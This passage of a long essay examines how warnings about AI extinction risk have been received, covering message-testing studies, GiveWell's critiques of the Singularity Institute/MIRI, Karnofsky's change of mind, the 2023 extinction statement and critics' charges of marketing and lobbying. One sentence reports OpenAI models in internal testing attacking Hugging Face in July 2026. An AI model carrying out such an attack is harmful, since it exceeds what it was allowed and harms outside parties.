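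They then tested messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using three messages on each of six themes. In each of fifteen rounds, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This is good evidence about which of those eighteen messages people prefer, but it doesn't show that the extinction messages failed, because the method can only rank messages against each other. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction headlines with no headlines and found that the extinction headlines raised concern. The ranking test also recorded what people chose on a screen, and nobody had to sign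 or join anything.

Trippenbach and colleagues did not test the three psychological reasons, and they say that applying these theories to AI is an inference from other fields. Their results fit poorly with the first reason, about reminders of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. So do stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite the surge of public interest in those stories as a model for campaigners. The third reason, about personal connection, explains these results much better.

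The paper found no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risks and suggested that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with them. But by September 2026, most Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about a threat to human survival, and YouGov found that worry among liberals had grown sharply since 2023. Such a rise would be hard to explain if people were incapable of engaging with the idea.

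However, the rise does not show that warnings of extinction work, because it came during a year of incidents and rapid progress. These events may have persuaded people when arguments had not, as events seem to have done in Engagious's second round. Conservatives' worry did not rise at all. Trippenbach and colleagues were mainly concerned with whether people would make AI a priority, and later evidence supports them on this. Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, although AI had risen faster than any other issue, and few voters in Jain's poll treated it as a leading issue. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed that poll with Jain, feared that only a crisis would change this.

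Their alternative is also uncertain, because they only hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to rules, such as safety tests before release, that also guard against catastrophe. They admit that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. Menon and Zhang's results add to the doubt, since messages about job losses made people more worried without making them want different policies. Engagious's finding may matter more to campaigners. People in its first round supported all six of the safety measures it described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so an advocate who wants a testing law may not need to convince voters that AI could kill them.

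A persuasive message can also be false. Blue Rose Research tested more than a thousand political videos and found that populist ones about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. Its example script tells viewers that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, responds that the figure has no credible basis. Campaigners who choose whichever messages test best may persuade people now but lose credibility later if the predicted job losses don't happen.

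### Correcting beliefs, and the science-fiction label

Persuading someone who has never thought about AI is different from correcting someone who already believes something false. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, discussed how to correct false beliefs in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), drawing mostly on research about climate change. Such beliefs are hard to dislodge and can still influence people who have accepted a correction, so Baum thought it was generally better to prevent them. He suggested educating prominent people before they speak about the subject and damaging the reputations of those who mislead. For false beliefs that have already spread, he recommended building expert agreement and publicizing it, addressing people's motives for holding the belief, warning people about a misleading claim before they encounter it, and explaining in detail why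 it is wrong.

For films, the advice about early warnings would mean telling an audience that they will probably think of the Terminator, then explaining that the danger does not depend on a machine hating anyone. Engagious's second script did something like the first step, but without a comparison group. Nobody seems to have properly tested any of Baum's advice on beliefs about superintelligence.

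*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments that tested the advice about expert agreement on a related subject. Telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for AI. Advocates can't do the same with a message about danger, because AI researchers don't agree on how dangerous AI is. Much of what outsiders believe also isn't misinformation. The belief that superintelligence is fifty years away, for example, is a forecast that fact-checkers can't yet correct.

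No published experiment appears to isolate how the science-fiction label affects an organisation's credibility. ITIF, for instance, used the label when it dismissed Blue Rose Research's finding that 69% of Americans expect superintelligent AI to be mostly harmful as "a science-fiction hypothetical". In the closest test, calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them, but that test concerned a technology rather than the people warning about it.

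The missing experiment would test whether calling a warning science fiction lowers trust in the organisation that issued it, and it would be easy to run. Participants would all read the same warning from the same organisation and be randomly split into three groups. One group would read nothing else, and another would also read a critic calling the warning science fiction. The third would read a critic who rejected it in other words, since any criticism might lower trust. The researchers could then ask participants how much they trusted the organisation, and give them a small sum to keep or donate to it. If answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point, detecting a difference of a tenth of a point would take roughly 1,600 people in each group, well within the budget of a study like Hoes and Gilardi's. The experiment would still miss most of the donors and officials whose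 opinions matter most to a small organisation, because few of them answer online surveys for pay.

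## How one early organisation was judged, 2000 to 2017

Few donors have publicly explained why they refused to fund an AI safety advocate. The best-documented refusals concern the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. The charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend it in both 2010 and 2012, and explained why each time. GiveWell's reasons concerned the Institute's plans, arguments and management more than whether intelligent machines were possible.

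Nearly all the evidence comes from people who worked for the Institute, gave it money or criticised it. Many of them knew each other and wrote on the same websites. People who found the Institute laughable and ignored it left no record, so the documents can show why some interested people hesitated, but not how many other donors dismissed the subject out of hand.

### What the Institute set out to do

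Yudkowsky was 20 when he founded the Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. MIRI now describes the original goal as speeding up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The Institute stated on its early tax forms that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe an AI whose goals fit with what people want. By 2003 he had concluded that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and the Institute turned most of its research towards that problem.

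The Institute's output looked odd for a research organisation. Yudkowsky wrote long documents about how to design a superhuman AI, and in 2001 the Institute began developing its own programming language, which it cancelled two years later. From 2006 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of blog posts about human reasoning, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of them. In 2010 he began publishing a Harry Potter story in which Harry thinks like a scientist, and it attracted readers who became some of the Institute's larger donors. But an academic who looked up the Institute would have found few research papers and a lot of work that looked like a hobby.

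The Institute did receive one mark of recognition in December 2009, when Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published a new edition of the field's standard textbook that mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky.

### The dispute over public relations

In August 2010 a graduate student in pure mathematics argued on LessWrong that the Institute was damaging its own cause. According to *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a listener who finds one of a speaker's claims unbelievable becomes less willing to think about anything else the speaker supports. A speaker with too little credibility could therefore increase existential risk just by talking about it, even if everything they said was true.

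The student's main example was Yudkowsky's answer about what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky said that one colleague would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety" and another would look out for "another Eliezer Yudkowsky", though he knew of nobody at the time who could take over. The student had met many clever people at graduate school, and most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. The student thought remarks like this one had put them off the whole subject, and advised donors to withhold money until the Institute made its staff more careful.

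In the student's account, doubt about the people who warn about intelligent machines spread to the subject itself, though doubt can also spread the other way. The evidence was thin, based on one student's acquaintances and a guess about their motives. Carl Shulman, who also wrote about existential risk, thought the Institute had done more to increase interest in the subject than to reduce it.

The student had also written to Michael Vassar, the Institute's president, and understood him to believe that people put off by such remarks were too irrational to be much use. The student was not sure this was what Vassar meant. If Vassar did believe this, it was convenient for the Institute, which could then blame its audience whenever it failed to persuade them.

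Some readers thought the student had been too gentle. One of them already took the risks seriously, but said that a recent quarrel, after which a well-known contributor had left the site, would make any newcomer suspect a cult. Several readers, who knew the group far better than most outsiders did, then turned to published checklists for recognising cults. One reported that the wider movement matched none of seven lists. Another applied two of the lists to LessWrong and found it a likely cult on both, while a third used the same two and concluded that it probably was not. Six years later, Cegłowski compared people worried about AI to a religious movement.

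In October 2010, the student admitted in *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* that the posts complaining about the Institute's public relations had themselves been a failure of communication. In February 2014, the student added a note to the original post, calling its picture of the Institute somewhat unrepresentative and its concerns legitimate but less important than they had seemed. The note also said that the criticisms did not apply to MIRI as it was in 2014. The student did not withdraw the general claim that a speaker who does not sound credible can harm a good cause.

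### GiveWell's first refusals

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with good evidence that their work succeeds. Readers kept asking about the Institute, and Karnofsky answered in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". He did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors to do good.

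He explained in the comments that he had heard many proposals for reducing existential risk, and none had convinced him that it would achieve more than ordinary good works. It also bothered him that the arguments for giving to such projects sounded as if they would be equally persuasive whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the staff.

Another worry was the puzzle Yudkowsky had named "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and threatens an absurdly large harm if he doesn't get it. His story is almost certainly false, but if the harm is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability seems to favour paying him. Karnofsky would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had confidence in the numbers, so he did not object to small probabilities as such. But he had no estimate of the Institute's chance of success, only a feeling that his mind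 could not assign it a low enough probability.

Nick Beckstead, who later worked with Karnofsky, replied that people can be confident a probability exceeds some threshold without knowing exactly what it is. He added that a voter in an American swing state has roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet people don't regard voting as a mugging. This answers anyone who rejects small probabilities in general, but it is a weaker reply to Karnofsky, who said he could not place the Institute's chance of success above any threshold. He thought most supporters of such charities gave these worries too little weight, but most non-supporters were "overly dismissive".

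GiveWell looked more closely in 2011. In February Karnofsky asked the Institute to list everything it was doing. The first item in the notes, published as Karnofsky (2011), was a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on topics such as nutrition. That summer he corresponded with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the Institute's donors. In the exchange, published as GiveWell (2011), Tallinn quoted a Google developer who had told other AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it’s annoying to admit that he’s right". Timelines records that Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic, was on their first call.

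### The critique of May 2012

On 11 May 2012 Karnofsky published his full case against the Institute on LessWrong. He thought it was too optimistic in one respect, and none of his technical objections was that it exaggerated the danger.

The Institute hoped to formally state what an AI should maximise, its "utility function", in a way that matched what people want. Karnofsky imagined that it had done so, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that the design was safe. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the system on. Cryptographers often prove that a system is secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". They can learn from the failure, but nobody could test an all-powerful machine before relying on it.

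Karnofsky proposed building "tools" instead of "agents". A tool such as Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best route and then drive the car. In most software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action. Karnofsky thought they could therefore build very capable tools that only reported their conclusions, and use those tools to study how to build safe agents. He complained that the Institute had barely discussed this and assumed that AGI would be an agent.

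He also thought the Institute's scenario was too specific, because it depended on a sudden jump to AGI. If specialised AI improved steadily instead, people would face AGI with much better tools, and theories written in 2012 would be useless. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

Karnofsky was also not sure that AGI was close enough to matter, that it would be as powerful as the Institute expected, or that it would attack people when it could bargain with them. But he wrote that he would have found the Institute's case strong if these had been the only objections.

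The rest of the critique was about the organisation. The table gives his main complaints and the answers that Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, later published.

| Karnofsky's complaint | His evidence | Muehlhauser's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its public arguments were weak | It had published a great deal without clearly answering his objections | The writing was often vague, and the Institute lacked the money and staff to improve it quickly |
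| It lacked impressive endorsements | Its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with its views | Mostly true, because it had not tried hard to get them, though the standard textbook discussed its work |
| It avoided tests of its own ability | It had few measurable goals or recognised achievements | Such tests are valuable but hard to find in research about events decades away |
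| It thought itself unusually rational | Its staff had not achieved what very rational people might be expected to | They were probably more rational than most people, but had often overestimated themselves |
| It did little research on its main subject | Its staff spent their time on blog posts, popular books and rationality training | It first had to attract donors and mathematicians |
| It lost $118,803 to theft in 2009 | This was more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080 | It had won court judgments against two former employees and tightened its controls |

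A donor could make most of these complaints about any badly run charity, but here they were also connected to the strangeness of the subject. GiveWell could judge a charity that hands out mosquito nets by its results, but the Institute was trying to prevent something that had never happened. Karnofsky wrote that he had to rely heavily on his impression of the staff because their mission was not to repeat something that had worked before. A theft or a boastful remark therefore does more harm to an organisation whose claim can't be tested than to one whose results donors can count.

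Some of the Institute's supporters told Karnofsky that even a weak organisation deserved money if it had a tiny chance of saving humanity. He rejected this argument as another Pascal's mugging, and pointed out that Yudkowsky and other leading figures at the Institute rejected it too. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money aside in a fund for reducing it. He thought reducing such risks was a promising cause, but said that caring about a cause was no reason to support the only organisation working on it.

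### What the Institute conceded

Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's critique before publication. He commented that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or mistaken in ways that the Institute had not yet explained clearly. Karnofsky counted this in the Institute's favour and printed the comment at the top of the critique. Muehlhauser had been in charge for only six months, which made it easier to admit past failures. He recalled that when he took over and telephoned the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

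Neither he nor Yudkowsky conceded the technical points. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky for his "detailed, engaged, and helpfully-meant" criticism, but argued that a powerful tool would have its own hidden dangers and that making it safe would take the same expertise as making an agent safe. Muehlhauser added that agents are more useful than tools, so even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might build an agent. He agreed that a Friendly AI would be very hard to build, but said that not trying would be worse.

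Later events have supported each side on a different point. Companies now compete to sell AI agents that work for hours without supervision, as Muehlhauser predicted in his argument about incentives. But Karnofsky seems to have been right that the Institute's theories would matter little to the systems people built. Those systems learn most of their behaviour from data and do not run on a hand-written utility function. According to MIRI, its leaders had become pessimistic by 2020 about whether its existing research would produce useful results in time.

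### How the subject became respectable

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to what MIRI had been arguing for years without much success, but stated more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. He recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that its positive reception greatly surprised him. Public figures praised it, the criticisms he saw did not seem strong, and friends in the field told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues. None of the critics he read used his own argument about tools.

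Stuart Russell's support mattered because nobody could call him an outsider. He argued that AI research would probably succeed, and that success without constraints would bring huge risks as well as huge benefits, so researchers should start working out how to get the benefits and avoid the risks. He also reported that senior researchers who had never expressed concern in public were privately starting to take the issue very seriously.

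In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico, and afterwards published an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind, an AI company Google had bought the year before. Karnofsky considered the letter too broad to be a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He was influenced more by reports from the meeting, which convinced him that AI researchers were not withholding strong counterarguments. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, also contributed.

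Bostrom's position as an Oxford professor probably helped persuade people who had rejected similar arguments from the writer of a Harry Potter story. But he also wrote more clearly, and growing excitement about deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, may have made powerful machines easier to imagine in 2014 than in 2010. Any of these differences could have changed a reader's mind.

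### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the question that had mattered most to him was why, if the danger was real, so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried about it. In 2012 he had supposed that the experts had strong reasons not to worry and were not bothering to explain them.

He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI. Many of their colleagues had little interest in the question and no particular argument against the warnings. Some were reluctant to discuss it because they feared seeming unserious. By early 2015 he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. The risks were partly technical and partly social and did not belong to any branch of computer science, so nobody had the job of studying them.

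An example with made-up numbers shows how much depended on this. Suppose a donor gives a strange claim a 10% chance of being right. He assumes that leading experts would have an 80% chance of endorsing it by now if it were right, and a 10% chance if it were wrong. When no endorsement comes, he should lower his estimate to about 2%. Then he learns that hardly any experts have looked at the claim, so he cuts the 80% figure to 15%. Their silence should now lower his estimate only from 10% to 9.5%.

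Ridicule had also influenced Karnofsky. In the longer Open Philanthropy account, he recalled that many people found MIRI's views "wacky" and "silly", and that he took this as a sign that good counterarguments existed. But some AI researchers had kept quiet because they did not want to look silly themselves. Their silence helped persuade donors like him that the idea was unsound, and donors' reluctance made it look even less respectable. A whole community can come to doubt a claim in this way even though hardly anyone in it has examined the argument.

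Supporters of the Institute had accused him at the time of relying on the absurdity heuristic. In 2016, after careful thought, he said it might have been a factor, "even a major one". But he remembered consciously distrusting very unusual conclusions that people with few achievements had drawn from short, simple arguments. His published reasons in 2012 were mostly about the Institute's plans and competence, but no one can now establish how much the strangeness of the subject contributed.

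He resolved to give less weight to missing endorsements and to spend more time investigating ideas that sound strange. He did not think his earlier views had been foolish, and said he would not necessarily call people unreasonable for still holding them.

Karnofsky was not neutral by then. He identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and that had long promoted concern about AI. He also shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. He thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in his change of mind. According to an editor's note on *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, he left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, and he later took a job at Anthropic. Anthropic did not exist in 2016, so the job cannot explain why he changed his mind, but it may affect how outsiders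 regard him now. Muehlhauser also moved within this circle, leaving MIRI in 2015 and going to work for Open Philanthropy. When members of such a small circle agree, an outsider should not count each one's view as a separate opinion.

### Whether critics kept changing their demands

Scott Alexander thought that critics of AI safety kept asking for better supporters and then rejecting the ones who appeared. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, he recalled that when he became interested in the subject around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone believed it "besides random Internet crackpots". After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were concerned, critics replied that celebrities might believe such things but real AI researchers knew better.

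In May 2015 Alexander answered with statements from ten prominent AI researchers, including Russell, and added Turing and Good. He chose people with distinguished careers who had spoken strongly about superintelligence more than once. The list disproves the claim that no real expert took the subject seriously, but it cannot show how common such views were, because Alexander selected people for holding them. It also includes both people who feared superintelligence and people who only expected it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, looked forward to robots as humanity's heirs.

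The accusation that critics changed their demands is harder to assess. The people who dismissed advocates as internet crackpots in 2007 may not be the people who dismissed Hawking in 2015, in which case nobody changed their demands. Asking to hear from AI researchers was also reasonable, since Hawking's work on black holes gave him no special knowledge of AI. One reader of the post then objected to the researchers too, arguing that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI. He compared them to astrophysicists who remain hopeful about life on Mars after repeated disappointments.

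Alexander replied that anyone who distrusts AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant has ruled out trusting anyone. Another reader pointed out that both groups could be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is true, but someone who holds this view should stop citing the lack of expert support as an objection, because no expert's support would change their mind.

Karnofsky had avoided this problem by saying in 2012 what would change his mind. He wrote, for instance, that clear statements from Thiel and Kurzweil endorsing the Institute's arguments would shift his views somewhat. Those statements did not come, but he changed his mind when Russell and others made better ones.

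Alexander also thought the two sides disagreed less than the newspapers suggested. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, described the singularity as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it", but he also said that people should think about the risk and design precautions. Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that both camps wanted a few bright people to start work on the problem, and neither wanted to panic or ban AI research. That agreement did not last, since MIRI now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until someone solves alignment.

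### Grants from a funder that still had doubts

Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, with Karnofsky as its main advocate. The same year it gave MIRI $500,000, despite strong reservations about the quality of MIRI's technical research. In 2017 it promised another $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine learning expert had reviewed one of MIRI's results very favourably. By July 2022 its grants to MIRI had passed $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That was about 27 times MIRI's budget for 2009.

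MIRI became better run between 2012 and 2016, and Karnofsky gave that as one of the smaller reasons for his change of mind. His view of the danger changed mostly because of developments outside MIRI.

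## How governments and the public have judged the warnings since 2023

By 2017 MIRI had won over a large funder, but few people outside its field had heard of it. On 30 March 2023 one of its warnings came up at a White House press briefing, and people in the room laughed. Over the next three years, critics increasingly treated such warnings as a sales pitch, a lobbying tactic or a conspiracy rather than a joke.

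### The White House briefing

Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about a new open letter on the risks of AI that called for a six-month pause in development. She pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the previous October. Doocy then quoted a MIRI expert as saying that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?"

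The transcript held by the American Presidency Project records laughter at this point, including from Jean-Pierre, who remarked on Doocy's delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy continued. "But is it?" She replied that there was "a comprehensive process in place" and that the administration took the matter very seriously, then thanked him for the drama and took the next question.

The reporters may have been laughing at Doocy's deadpan question rather than at the warning. Jean-Pierre did not call the warning absurd, but she did not discuss extinction either.

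Doocy had also left out that the expert, Yudkowsky, was warning about superhumanly smart AI, so the warning could seem to be about ChatGPT. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes Yudkowsky at greater length. He had called everyone's death "the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI" under anything like present conditions. But he had hardly tried to sound moderate, since he also called this outcome "the obvious thing that would happen".

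Campaigners came to use the scene as a standard example of ridicule. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* cites it and argues that laughter makes the next person less willing to raise the subject, especially a politician who fears looking crazy. It quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said it had been "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried".

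### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It had more than 350 signatures, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Others who signed include Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig, professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia.

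The March letter called for a pause, and no executive of a major AI company signed it. The May statement did not give a date, explain a mechanism or propose a specific law, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

After that, critics could no longer say that only cranks believed in the danger. But the field was still divided. Meta's leaders did not sign, and IT Brew (2023) noted that Yann LeCun was absent. He led AI research there and had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio.

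The statement also gave critics a new argument, because Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all ran companies building the technology they warned about.

### Warnings as advertising

The accusation that the warnings were marketing appeared in the first day's coverage. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) quoted the paper's own columnist, Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for an executive like Altman. On this view, investors and customers who hear that a product might end the world will conclude that it is very powerful.

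PauseAI replies that many of the people giving warnings are scientists with nothing to gain, and that companies rarely benefit when people fear their products. It also says that AI companies said almost nothing about the risks until May 2023, but this is overstated. Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He therefore held this view before he had an AI product to advertise, although it may have helped him recruit staff and raise money later that year.

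Hinton is a better example for the campaigners. He left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, so his warnings are less likely to be marketing for the company.

If the accusation is true of a particular executive, that executive's warning may be worthless as evidence of danger, but that does not make it evidence of safety. A listener might think that the head of an AI company would warn of extinction nine times in ten whether or not the danger were real, because the warning sells the product either way. Hearing the warning should then neither raise nor lower her estimate of the probability that the danger is real.

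### Warnings as a route to favourable rules

On the day of the statement, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suggested another motive. He noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and wondered whether its campaign was linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. He wrote that social media companies such as Facebook had used a similar method, asking for regulation and then getting a say when politicians wrote the laws.

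Regulation can protect large companies. If a law required $10 million of safety testing for each new model, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on testing a model, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The start-up might give up, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor.

Whether a safety law would hold back small competitors depends on its details. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which would have spared most start-ups. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. OpenAI's opposition fits poorly with the claim that large AI companies want safety laws mainly to hold back small competitors, although it may have been hoping for a federal law that suited it better.

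Opponents of regulation also contradict one another about how it would affect AI companies. Critics in 2023 suspected executives of seeking rules that would make them richer. In 2026 President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules cannot both enrich and bankrupt a company, so an outsider has to read the proposal to find out who is right.

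### Warnings that repay the person who gives them

In a Halloween letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, gave the most complete list of motives that might lead people who know a lot about AI to describe scenarios "based less on science than science fiction". He wrote that some companies had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who release their models openly, and that some entrepreneurs used the danger to attract investors, since a technology that can destroy the world "has to be worth a lot!" Others, he argued, could present themselves as saviours offering a safe product or law, or sell help with complying with the new rules.

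His most interesting suggestion is that attention and praise can lead honest researchers to more extreme views. A researcher gets attention and praise for a mild remark about danger, and more for a stronger one. Because people like to be consistent with what they have already said, she finds it hard to back down, and after a few years she sincerely holds a view she would once have found extreme.

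This could happen, but Ng cites no study of whether it has. The same process could also make someone more dismissive of the warnings, since an engineer who reassures an audience of investors gets applause too. PauseAI makes the opposite argument to Ng's, that people who work on AI resist the warnings because accepting them would be painful. As first-hand evidence, it quotes Bengio, who said of himself that it was very hard for the ego to accept that one's life's work "might actually be very dangerous to humanity".

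Ng added that the motives behind any specific person's actions are "hard to guess", and that he therefore usually argues about what a policy would do. People who use his list tend to leave out this caveat. Ng also declared his own interest as a strong supporter of open-source AI.

### Warnings as a distraction

Other critics think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that readers are not distracted this way, but the experiments did not test legislators or funders.

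In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who has attended many policy discussions, argues that promising superhuman machines in six to ten years makes people trust today's fragile systems too much. An official who believes that a model is nearly superhuman may let it decide who gets benefits. He also thinks these promises shield companies from scrutiny, because people ask for laws to stop AGI from controlling society, "neatly avoiding discussions of how AI companies might".

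The Center for AI Safety raised both concerns. Its press release said that addressing harms people were already suffering was crucial, and its list of risks included personalised disinformation as well as machines that escape control. But the press release does not determine how legislators spend their time. Salvaggio's worry about misplaced trust would also apply to optimistic predictions about AI, perhaps more so, since a person who has heard that a machine may deceive its makers has some reason not to let it run a benefits office.

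### A case for slower change

Some critics make arguments that do not depend on the warnings being silly or their supporters dishonest. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), for example, makes a detailed case of this kind against expecting sudden upheaval.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes three steps: the invention of an AI method, the development of a useful product, and the changes organisations make to how they work in order to use it. Each step has its own pace. The last can take decades and is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. One of the paper's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when its maker tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Similarly, passing the bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's job,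 because exams test what is easy to test.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence always brings greater power. Some tasks, such as forecasting political events, may depend so much on chance that no machine could do much better than a well-equipped team of people. If so, people will keep control of AI with the methods they use for other dangerous technology, including audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do unsupervised. They therefore recommend making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved companies, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' safeguards.

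This case is weakest on harm that can occur before a model is adopted. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing. AI companies can also use a model for their own research as soon as it works, before any customer buys it. But the attack did not become a catastrophe, and stronger defences of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help against future attacks.

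A 2023 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, made the related argument that AI was an incremental step in a decades-long trend. It credited AI's supposed scientific discoveries to the human scientists who had recast old problems in a form that machines could handle. That fairly described much of the work in 2023, but it is harder to apply to the Navier–Stokes proof.

### Are sceptics shut out?

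Salvaggio reports that sceptics have trouble being heard in discussions of AI safety. He compares attending a conference on AGI to attending a service of someone else's religion. People treat his doubts as a failure of imagination or a sign that he has not kept up. Others apologise and insist they are not sceptics before they raise doubts, and he thinks this gains them credibility. People who assume AGI is inevitable have also shaped the vocabulary of AI policy, so anyone who uses different words sounds like an outsider.

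He calls advocates "well-meaning experts and professionals" and believes they have been more successful than sceptics at persuading lawmakers and journalists. He partly credits science fiction, because decades of stories prepared people to believe in the danger. Advocates have often complained that the same stories make their subject look ridiculous.

His evidence is his own experience, and a conference on AGI attracts people who expect it. An advocate at a meeting of sceptics might feel just as lonely. Some of his confidence also looks misplaced a year later. He wrote in October 2025 that apparent improvements in AI were often design tricks that made systems seem more trustworthy, but a design trick cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis. Still, if people at these meetings do apologise for doubting, organisers will hear fewer objections than their guests have, and may mistake politeness for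 agreement.

### Doubt that someone promotes for gain

People can doubt sincerely, but they can also spread doubt for profit. When researchers linked cigarettes to cancer in the 1950s, American tobacco companies promoted the idea that the science was unsettled. They only had to keep the question open, not prove that smoking was safe, because politicians hesitate to regulate a danger that experts still seem to dispute. Industries later used the same method against rules on acid rain and global warming.

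Superintelligence suits this method well. Government restrictions could cost large companies money, experiments cannot remove the uncertainty, and a campaign could amplify the plentiful honest doubt that already exists. Even so, there was little sign of such a campaign in 2018. Sceptics mostly argued in articles and journals and bought no advertising. The clearest hint of an ulterior motive came from academics, some of whom seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field from another AI winter.

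By 2026, the debate involved more money and political power. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI companies rely on, called the risks overblown. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes some people who served under President Biden. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that September's warnings were a coordinated "psyop", timed for the elections and aimed at open-source AI.

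All these people have an interest in lighter regulation, but that does not prove they exaggerate their doubts about the danger. Historians could show that tobacco companies were insincere because the companies' internal documents came out. Nobody seems to have published anything comparable from an AI or chip company. Sacks's accusation has the same weakness, since funding for advocates is not evidence that they are pretending.

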